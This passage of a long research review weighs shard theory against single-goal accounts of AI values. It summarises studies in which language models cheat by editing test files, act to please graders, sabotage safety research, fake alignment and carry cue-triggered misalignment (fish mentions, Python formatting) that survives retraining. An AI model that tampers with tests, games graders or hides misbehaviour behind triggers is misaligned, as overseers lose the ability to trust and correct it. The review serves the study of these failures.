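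Another experiment used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured whether these models would build lists in the style they believed the grader preferred.

| Model | Average gap before training that taught cheating | Average gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
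| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why a model changes how it builds lists. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, the training seems to have produced a more general tendency to satisfy graders. The original model already had a gap of 33 points, which shows that models can have this tendency before anyone trains them to cheat.

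The results on how reward-seeking grows come from one training run, and all the o3 versions predate safety training. Most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed, and Turner's 60 per cent estimate concerns only the first kind. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by teaching a model that certain grades are recorded but never used to train it or decide whether to release it. A model that sought approval only to avoid being changed would then have no reason to seek those grades.

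The late version of o3 comes close to Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, because it gave up the task when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. But it could have chosen honesty for other reasons, so this wasn't a clean choice between reward and the task. In another test, the user asked for an odd number while an attached note showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and in one published example the late version answered with an even number. Across the tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two saved versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. That is well below Turner's threshold of 70 per cent, and most of these tests didn't involve tampering with reward.

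### What Turner and his critics say now

Turner maintains that his 2022 claim has held up. He argues that people who cite cheating as a refutation confuse two meanings of "reward hacking", and that models still don't try to maximise the reward signal itself. He is right that cheating alone doesn't refute him. But when he wrote this, he also said nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI took an action. Højmark and colleagues have since provided at least a partial test, and their results are less favourable to him than the studies of cheating are.

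He has withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that an agent, like a person, would learn about reward too late for reward-seeking to become its main goal. He now says he had not appreciated that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early and be strengthened by the process he described. He also considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did then, because models may imitate the stereotype of an AI that craves reward, and because it now seems easy to deliberately train a model to prioritise reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself.

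Some readers gave his distinction less weight than he did. One suggested that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If this tendency grew, it could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward. Another asked why it matters whether a model would overwrite its reward, since deployed models usually have no reward signal to overwrite. A third replied that future systems may keep learning after release, and that developers who expected a true reward optimizer would work more on securing the reward and less on looking for other hidden goals.

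Shard theory can accommodate a model that seeks reward in some settings. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might think about graders when it writes code and rely on habits of pleasing users when it chats. A shard theorist could say that coding tasks had strengthened a grader-shard, but to make this a prediction, the theorist would have to say beforehand where that shard should be inactive. For example, if training used automatic graders only on coding tasks, the model's beliefs about the grader should affect its code much more than its advice about a friend. An equally large effect on both would suggest a general desire for reward.

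## Whether language models have many context-bound values or one consistent set

Under shard theory, all of a language model's values should depend on context, and seeking reward in some settings while ignoring it in others would be one example. A model should rank the same outcomes differently in contexts that resemble different parts of its training. The single-goal account predicts that a model will rank them the same way in every context, or at least that its rankings will become more consistent across contexts as models become more capable.

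Under both accounts, a model can act differently when the facts differ, just as someone who always wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only when it rains. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to keep the outcomes fixed and change something that doesn't affect them, such as whether the model is writing a news article or a school essay.

In a 2023 discussion of the maze network and its several goals, Turner disputed a critic's prediction that by the time AI systems reached human-level ability, or sooner, people would predict their behaviour better by treating them as pursuing fixed goals than as having shards. He thought that people could already use shards to predict the behaviour of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that the critic's view predicted it poorly. He offered to bet but set no terms, and he admitted that he didn't always know what structure people had in mind when they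 described an agent as maximising utility. A fair bet would require both sides to write down probabilities for a model's choices in contexts that neither had seen.

### Consistency in answers to direct questions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

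Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability, using the normal curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula can fit a model's choices well only if they are mostly consistent, and it fitted more capable models better. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, were also rarer in more capable models. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

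The single-goal account predicts these trends, but shard theory is also compatible with most of them, because nearly all the questions came in the same context. Suppose a model has two influences, one towards pleasing readers and one towards avoiding harm. Option X scores 3 on the first and 1 on the second, while option Y scores 1 and 2. If both influences count equally, X wins by 4 to 3. In a context where avoiding harm counts three times as much, Y wins by 7 to 6. Each option has a single total within a given context, so choices made in that context contain no cycles. Low rates of cycling therefore can't show that the same ranking would hold in another context.

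Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. This counts against a version of shard theory in which any change of context alters a model's values. But the software extracts had nothing to do with the choice, and the researchers still asked the model directly which state of the world it preferred.

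Some results fit less well with a fixed goal. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. A model that discounts the future this way would reverse some of its choices as the payment dates approached, as many people do. So although larger models were more consistent in one respect, they also came closer to this human inconsistency. The simplest explanation is that they learned both from human writing.

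Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. An agent with a goal to protect would do the same. But these were answers about imagined futures, and Mazeika and colleagues do not take them as evidence that current models resist changes to their values.

### The same choices inside different tasks

A year later, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether context changes models' choices. It gave five models the same pairwise choices while they worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The full study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

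In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and on matters of fact, such as life expectancy. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task mattered much more than rewording the question. It produced a statistically significant change in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. Changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5 per cent, which is about what chance alone would produce at the significance threshold the researchers used.

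In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events and the fate of AI systems. The overall rankings were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. A correlation that high means that roughly nine in ten pairs of outcomes keep the same order. Someone who knew a model's ranking in one task could therefore predict most of its choices in another without assuming that the model has shards.

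Many of those pairs are easy, however, because almost any model chooses a dollar over a nuclear war. Choices between more closely valued outcomes changed more, and 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Rankings of outcomes involving human life, animal welfare and the model's own survival were among the least stable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

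Trhlik and colleagues suggest that more capable language models are more sensitive to context, which would be the opposite of what the single-goal account predicts. Their figures support this suggestion only on some measures.

| Model | Comparisons between tasks with a significant rank change | Average rank change, in places out of 50 | Typical ratio of largest to smallest relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
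| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

The last column shows how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied across the five conditions for the median pair. Claude was the most sensitive model and the smaller Llama the least, both by that measure and by the number of significant changes. But their rankings shifted by almost the same number of places on average, and the larger Llama's shifted less than the smaller one's. A capable model may simply answer with less random variation, which makes small shifts easier to detect. With five models from four developers, the study can't show a trend in either direction.

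The study also can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. A model whose only goal was to write a convincing Reddit post would choose what a Reddit user might choose. In the country experiment, all five models shifted towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when they had no task. Their developers trained them with different rewards, so the shared shift more likely comes from text they were all trained on. The shifts would support shard theory more strongly if they varied with what each developer had rewarded.

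*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's judgements fit a single set of dollar values, and finds that the answers also depend on how the questions are asked. It notes that people's stated willingness to pay depends on framing too, so a useful study would compare models with the people whose judgements they stand in for. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares short answers to everyday dilemmas with longer answers that give five or ten arguments. Models' answers were more consistent after alignment training than before it, but how consistent they were varied with the number of arguments. Training can therefore make a model's values more uniform without making them independent of the format.

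### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

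If context means the subject of the conversation, as in a simple version of shard theory, training on code should strengthen only influences that are active around code and leave the rest of the model's behaviour much the same. Emergent misalignment counts against this version because behaviour changed outside code too. The result also surprised researchers who did not know about shard theory.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, to compare the model before and after training on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then changed the activity of each one to see what it did. Ten had strong effects. They called the most important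 one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

A feature that influences answers about money, medicine and politics seems to fit Millidge's alternative, in which a network first works out what the situation calls for and then acts accordingly, better than it fits a collection of local influences. A language model is trained on the words of countless characters, so training it to write insecure code could make it more likely to answer as a character who would sabotage a user. Such a character would be malicious about other things too, so on this persona account we would expect the effects to extend beyond code.

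Most experiments of this kind use supervised training, in which researchers supply the answers. But Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This too produced broad misalignment, and some of the models mentioned other characters in their reasoning, including a "bad boy persona". The result matters for shard theory because a reward is a single number and can't describe a malicious character as a written answer might. The model must therefore already have had something like that character for the reward to strengthen.

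A related experiment suggests that the earlier values remain even when training changes the model's behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adding a direction for honesty, taken from the model before this training, cut the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method. The model's internal representation of honesty was still there and could affect its behaviour.

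### When a cue brings the bad behaviour back

Later experiments found something much closer to what shard theory predicts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes, some of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The poisonous recipes all included fish or seafood. When they made up 20 per cent of the training set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave some when prompts mentioned the sea. It gave a misaligned answer 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

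Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of plain questions. That rose to 25 per cent when the prompt told it to format its answer like Python code.

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 such examples. Misaligned answers almost vanished under ordinary prompts, but with the Python format 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. Retraining removed most of the behaviour but left some that appeared only with the cue.

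A very simple learner can show both the broad effect and the local one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of a malicious answer are

−6 + g + c·x

where x is 1 if the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise. The weight g affects every answer, and c affects only answers to prompts that look like code.

1. Before training, both weights are 0, and the model gives a malicious answer about 0.25 per cent of the time.
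2. Training on insecure code alone changes g and c equally, because every example involves both. If each rises to 3, the model gives malicious answers to half of the code prompts and to about 5 per cent of the others.
3. If the training set also contains harmless conversations, they push g back towards 0, and the insecure code pushes c up towards 6. The model still gives malicious answers to half of the code prompts, but its rate elsewhere returns to 0.25 per cent.

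Whether a new behaviour spreads depends on whether the training examples include a contrast. Shard theory can explain emergent misalignment by treating "a user has asked the assistant something" as the context that training strengthened. But this explanation doesn't depend on shards, because any learner with a general weight and a specific one would behave the same way.

The persona account explains the cues at least as well. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a mention of fish calls up a different character. If training on poisonous fish recipes instead built a narrow influence, as on the shard account, a mention of fish should mainly make the model's recipes and other advice about food dangerous. If the cue calls up a character, many kinds of bad behaviour should return together. The models gave malicious answers about earning money and passing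 the time, which were not in the recipes, so this experiment favours the persona account. A shard theorist could reply that training strengthened a computation for malice in general, but this reply would have been more convincing if made before the result.

Some of the cues also worked more through their wording than their meaning. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led models to identify as Hitler at a substantial rate, although the rate varied greatly between training runs. This fits poorly with the claim that most shards respond to things in the world model, since a model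 responding to the instruction's meaning should have become less likely to play Hitler.

Shard theory most needs a way to predict which contexts a piece of training will affect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly across test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. If researchers could use such measurements to forecast where a behaviour will appear, they could test claims about similar contexts without deciding afterwards what counts as similar.

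### What counts as reinforcement in a language model

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from predicting text and from supervised training, not from reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences to one another, and they suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, we can't learn much about what reward does from how consistent those preferences are or how they vary between tasks.

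A defender could answer that supervised training is reinforcement in all but name. In the simple rule given at the start, setting the reward to 1 leaves

Δθ = α · ∇ log π(a | s)

which is also the change a network undergoes when someone trains it to give answer a to prompt s. The difference is that in reinforcement learning the model produced the answer itself. That difference may matter. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to give such answers, repeating the instruction later led to misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers. The figure was 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them, and in that case similar or opposite instructions no longer had any visible effect.

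The defence is also too broad. Training a model to predict the next word of a text uses the same formula, so every stage of training would count as reinforcement, and anything that training had strengthened would count as a shard. The claim that reward in particular builds values would then be empty for language models.

### Agents that reason at length

Most of the evidence comes from short answers, but current AI agents can reason and act for hours. One participant in the March 2026 discussion accepted shard theory for current models but expected reflection to turn later ones into maximisers, and called the theory a better account of animals than of adult humans. People can notice that their habits conflict and decide which to keep, and AI agents with more time to reflect might do the same.

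Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the closest thing to a measurement. They divide a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 14, its squared error is 16, all of it from bias. If it answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average squared error is also 16, but all of it comes from variance. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

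In models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so the pattern did not arise only because hard questions lead to longer reasoning. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were just as scattered or more so. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter in every model except Sonnet 4.

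This counts against the idea that longer reasoning automatically makes behaviour more unified. But most of the tasks were science questions and programming problems, and an agent with one fixed goal could still make inconsistent mistakes in chemistry. Shard theory predicts different choices in different contexts, while Hägele and colleagues mostly measured how answers to the same question varied. They also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could become the main kind of error as models improve.

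*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* suggests that language models could be capable without pursuing any overall goal because they are huge collections of short computations that can feed into one another, with training selecting the useful ones. Its author would have expected in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly. Instead, the author saw models try one strategy after another, and cheat or blackmail people opportunistically, without hiding it carefully or making it part of a larger plan.

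The author concedes that long chains of thought complicate this picture, because each step can build on the last. Several readers argued this further. One compared the model's short computations to the crude mechanisms behind single human thoughts, which together produce careful plans. Another noted that a model can look back at its own earlier internal states as well as its written words, so it carries more information from step to step than the author assumed. The author also anticipates the reply "Just you wait", meaning that stronger models may yet behave as people feared. That reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think they will.

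A bolder essay, *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, extends shard theory to all AI agents trained by current methods. An ordinary utility function U(s) gives each state of the world s a fixed value. The essay replaces it with U(s, c), where the value also depends on the context c, and argues that context-free agents are rare because there are far more functions U(s, c) than U(s). With three states, four contexts and two possible values, for example, there are 2³ = 8 functions U(s) and 2¹² = 4,096 functions U(s, c), so only one in 512 of the latter ignores the context.

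Belrose and Pope rejected this kind of counting when others used it to predict scheming. Training does not pick functions at random, and most of the 4,096 would make an agent useless. The essay has a better argument about what training can distinguish. Suppose the quickest route to a reward at D runs from A through B and C. One agent wants D all along. Another wants B when at A, C when at B, and D when at C. They behave identically, so rewarding success can't favour one over the other.

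That holds only until something blocks the way from B to C. Then the agent that wants D looks for a detour, while the other keeps trying to reach C. Developers now train agents on long and varied tasks in which plans often fail, and such training should favour agents that keep an aim at least until the task ends. The aim need not carry over to the next task. An agent could work persistently on fixing a bug in the morning and on meeting a sales target in the afternoon without having a goal that covers both.

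The essay also claims that intelligence and stable preferences are independent, so even a superintelligent system might drop a dangerous plan when its circumstances changed. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to stop itself from changing its mind, as people do when they lock money away in a pension. The essay considers this unlikely, partly because a system might regard the way its values change as part of its identity. That is possible, but nobody has evidence about how often reflection leads to that conclusion.

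### A test of whether reflection unifies values

To address the question directly, researchers could train versions of an agent at several levels of capability, rewarding speed over caution in coding tasks and caution over speed in medical ones. They would then have each version choose between the same two outcomes in both settings. The agent would have to carry out its choice, since a stated choice might reflect only what readers want to hear.

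Next, the researchers would show each agent its own conflicting choices and let it decide how long to think about them, without telling it to be consistent. Half the copies would do this during a coding task and half during a medical one. All would keep their notes and later make new choices in both settings and in some unfamiliar ones.

Suppose an agent makes different choices in the two settings 30 per cent of the time before reflection, and changes its mind 5 per cent of the time within a single setting. If reflection unifies values, the 30 per cent should fall to about 5, the fall should be larger in more capable agents, and copies that reflected in different settings should end up with the same ranking. If the gap stays near 30 per cent even in the most capable agents, values remain tied to context despite reflection. Copies might also become consistent but disagree with one another.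 For example, those that reflected while coding might prefer speed everywhere, while those that reflected in medicine might prefer caution. Reflection would then give each copy a single set of values, but which set it got would depend on the context in which it reflected.

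## Whether a model's values can be forecast from its training

Shard theory's most ambitious claim is that developers could learn to predict an agent's final values from its reward schedule, meaning which tasks it gets, in what order, and what earns a reward in each. They could then choose a schedule that produces the values they want. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, a short post from Turner's research group, proposes mastering the theory of how trained systems form values and using it to give a powerful language model a chosen value, such as niceness. Researchers would then work on the remaining problems with that model's help. The post admits that this is "easier said than done".

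### Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds

Turner made the claim most concrete in 2022 by describing how to train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The AI in his story eventually kills everyone. He accepted that outcome because he only wanted to know whether the AI would value what its trainers intended. He made up many of the details, but expected the outline to work with some sensible version of them.

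| Training | What it should produce |
|---|---|
| The agent learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds | A concept of a diamond much like the human one |
| Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects | A simple diamond-shard: if a diamond is nearby, approach it |
| They set harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each | A diamond-shard that can plan, plus weaker shards for games, power and human approval |
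| They reward it for choosing an even chance of five diamonds over a certain two | A preference for whatever gives more diamonds on average (2.5 against 2) |
| Training continues until the agent understands its own training | An agent that protects its interest in diamonds from further change |

The sapphires and chairs matter because a diamond also fits other concepts, such as "gem" and "shiny thing". Turner expected training to strengthen "diamond" most if it was the only concept that separated the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. At this stage the agent can't yet connect its thoughts over many steps and doesn't know that anyone is training it, so it can't behave well just to protect some other goal.

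Turner also listed the shards the finished agent would have and when each would be active. For example, the diamond-shard would dominate in most situations, and a game-playing shard would become active near a video game. This is close to a forecast, but he gave no strengths or probabilities, and nobody has trained such an agent.

### Would the agent learn the right thing?

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares argued that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds would produce a robot that approaches diamonds but never learns to think. If the trainers then added tasks that required thought, they would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the harder tasks in his plan already required thought, and he agreed that the agent would acquire other goals too. They therefore disagree mainly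 about how strong the agent's interest in diamonds would be compared with its other goals, and the plan provides no way to calculate that.

Soares also expected the agent to value the wrong things, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Turner asked why the agent would value these instead of diamonds rather than in addition to them. He accepted that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably prevent it.

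Another critic pointed out that trainers make systematic mistakes when they give rewards. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because this made human raters think it had grasped the ball. A shard that exploits such errors gets more reward than one that responds only to what the trainers meant to reward. A defender replied that the network would probably learn many slightly different versions of "diamond" at once, and might end up preferring cut and polished stones to rough ones. This is plausible, but a forecast would then have to cover the whole mix of versions.

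Soares's last worry was that reflection could change an agent's values. Many people who could not kill a hundred thousand people one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this conflict might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. Turner answered that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any new values that led to fewer diamonds. This is a good argument if the diamond-shard already controls the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect. One reader expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power, to control them instead. Another suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the agent for reaching the right conclusion there. Shard theory is compatible with all three views.

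### Choices that the plan leaves open

*Shard theory alignment requires magic*, by Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, lists the decisions that such a plan leaves to the trainers. By "magic" Steiner meant any step that nobody yet knows how to carry out. If the tasks are too easy, the agent can succeed with habits that have nothing to do with the intended value. If they become hard too quickly, it may settle for a poor strategy. For example, a beginner who plays chess only against a top program and gets a reward for each captured piece will learn to trade pieces rather than to win. If the agent starts to protect its values too early, it will keep crude ones, and if it starts too late, it may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

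Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself, and that the plan might still work for most reasonable choices if agents pick up good values easily. Steiner asked how anyone could find that out in advance. He added that any process is robust only to a certain range of changes, and that people who misunderstand a problem can easily make choices outside it. Steiner's argument is stronger, because even if the plan worked, developers would have no good reason to trust it beforehand. Steiner suggested studying simple video games and simulated robots first, and building models that predict how the sequence of tasks affects what an agent does in new situations.

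*Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* lists requirements for the plan that Thomas Kwa drew up with Udell. The relationship between reward and behaviour must be simple enough to learn from experiments, and it must hold across many training set-ups and in much more capable systems. Developers must also be able to work backwards from the behaviour they want. Kwa also doubted that bargaining between shards explains how people settle their values. He traced his own concern for animals to its status in his culture, an abstract comparison with human suffering, and a month as a vegan that changed his moral intuitions.

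Kwa thought shard theory still faced the older problem that agents who behave identically in training may differ afterwards. He suggested that shard theory's problems might be no easier than those of the standard approach, in which developers write down a good objective and then try to make the AI adopt it. Turner objected, and Kwa softened his claim, saying only that it was unclear whether shard theory's problems were much easier. But Kwa's requirements don't depend on this comparison, and experiments can test some of them.

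### Same training, different results

Small random differences in training can greatly affect what a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small final part that gives the answer. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

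The researchers then used sentences designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it contains the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The copies' accuracy on cases of this kind ranged from zero to 66.2 per cent. Their scores varied much less on most other kinds of sentence in the test.

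*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies using the word-matching shortcut and those using sentence structure ended up in separate "basins", regions of weight settings that work well, with worse settings in between. So the two groups had learned different solutions, and further training of the same kind might not bring them together.

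Training a larger model doesn't necessarily give more repeatable results. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After they allowed for chance differences due to the limited number of test questions, error rates had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, or about 100 times as much variance. The larger model is known to train unstably in this setting, so the ratio may not apply to other tasks.

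Chan found something similar in small networks that learn clock-style addition. He trained four copies of the same transformer on the same data, using every example at each step so that the order of the examples could not matter. Different random starting weights led the copies to represent numbers with different sets of waves. Three copies used four main frequencies, and one used three.

None of these networks had learned values, so the results are only indirect evidence about shard theory. They support its claim that what a network learns depends strongly on the path of training, but they cast doubt on the claim that developers can choose an agent's values through the reward schedule. Developers can change the order of the tasks if that determines the values, but if the random starting weights determine them, the same schedule can produce different values each time.

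The proportion of the variation between agents that someone could forecast from the schedule is at most

variance between schedules / (variance between schedules + variance within a schedule)

Suppose researchers measure how often agents admit their mistakes. If the standard deviation is 20 points between the averages for different schedules and 10 points between copies trained on the same schedule, a forecast based on the schedule can explain at most 400/(400 + 100), or 80 per cent, of the variance. If the standard deviation between copies is 40 points, the limit falls to 400/(400 + 1,600), or 20 per cent. In that case, developers could train many copies and keep one they liked, but they would need a test that reveals the differences. Ordinary test questions would not have separated McCoy and colleagues' best copies from their worst.

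Turner had a reason to expect more regularity. Pope had pointed him to a 2020 paper by Guy Hacohen and colleagues, which found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in common datasets in much the same order. This suggests that training is partly predictable. However, the finding concerns performance on familiar kinds of data, where the BERT copies also agreed, giving the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. Forecasts of values have to cover unfamiliar situations, where the copies differed most.

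### How framing changes the effects of cheating

Recent work on reward hacking is more relevant to the question because it measures harmful behaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims in other settings. When they told a model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat but did not become misaligned more broadly.

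Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. Its average score on ten measures of misalignment, including how often it framed a human colleague for breaking the law, also rose. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as the models from those runs.

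The reward and the final rate of cheating were nearly the same with and without the prompt, but the models generalised differently. A forecaster who knew only what had earned reward would therefore have failed to predict the difference. A natural explanation under shard theory is that reward may strengthen thoughts about following instructions when the model has permission to cheat, and thoughts about getting away with something when it doesn't. The persona account explains the result equally well, because only the model without permission is acting like a dishonest character.

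No one appears to have published a forecast of the result based on either theory. Two groups had already found that inoculation prompts worked when researchers supplied the training answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried them in reinforcement learning, where they also worked, but the effect may not be reliable. In 2026, Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models they tested.

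Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the belief before the reinforcement learning. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. There was good reason to expect this to work, since the same message had worked as a prompt and other researchers had used such documents to implant beliefs that held up under questioning. After this training, the model defended the belief, even in debates, and rated its own cheating more favourably.

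It was reasonable to expect the documents to protect the model, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned with them than without them. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs with neither documents nor an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest in the group of four, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

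Jose and Stastny suspected that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested this by writing 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat had not made the original model reason this way, but it had that effect on the model trained on the documents. They also describe related work in which Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method to link a taste for certain cheeses to pro-American values. Training a model on one then brought out the other.

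Their experiments used one model and one set of tasks, so the distinction between new and old associations remains tentative. If it holds, a forecaster would need to know what the model associates with a behaviour before reward strengthens it. Turner's plan relies on earlier training to supply the concept of a diamond. In a real model, that concept would come with associations such as wealth and theft, and rewarding the agent for approaching diamonds might strengthen those too.

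### When two sets of examples interact

A simple way to forecast the effect of a training schedule would be to measure what each part does and add up the results. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this can fail badly. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, always to answer in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but a model can pass on traits through unrelated data to another model that started from the same weights.

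A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. Those lists had nothing to do with German either, but the copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered other people in English. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking copy raised the rate to at most 4 per cent.

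Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of working out what the German goes with. In the first 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, and training mostly attributes the German to the task. The additional lists contain the task without Michael and without any trace of German, so training attributes it to Michael instead. They describe the proportion of the trait that appears in response to the name as

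L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q · n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of lists from the German-speaking copy, n₂ is the number of added lists, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 lists alone give

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

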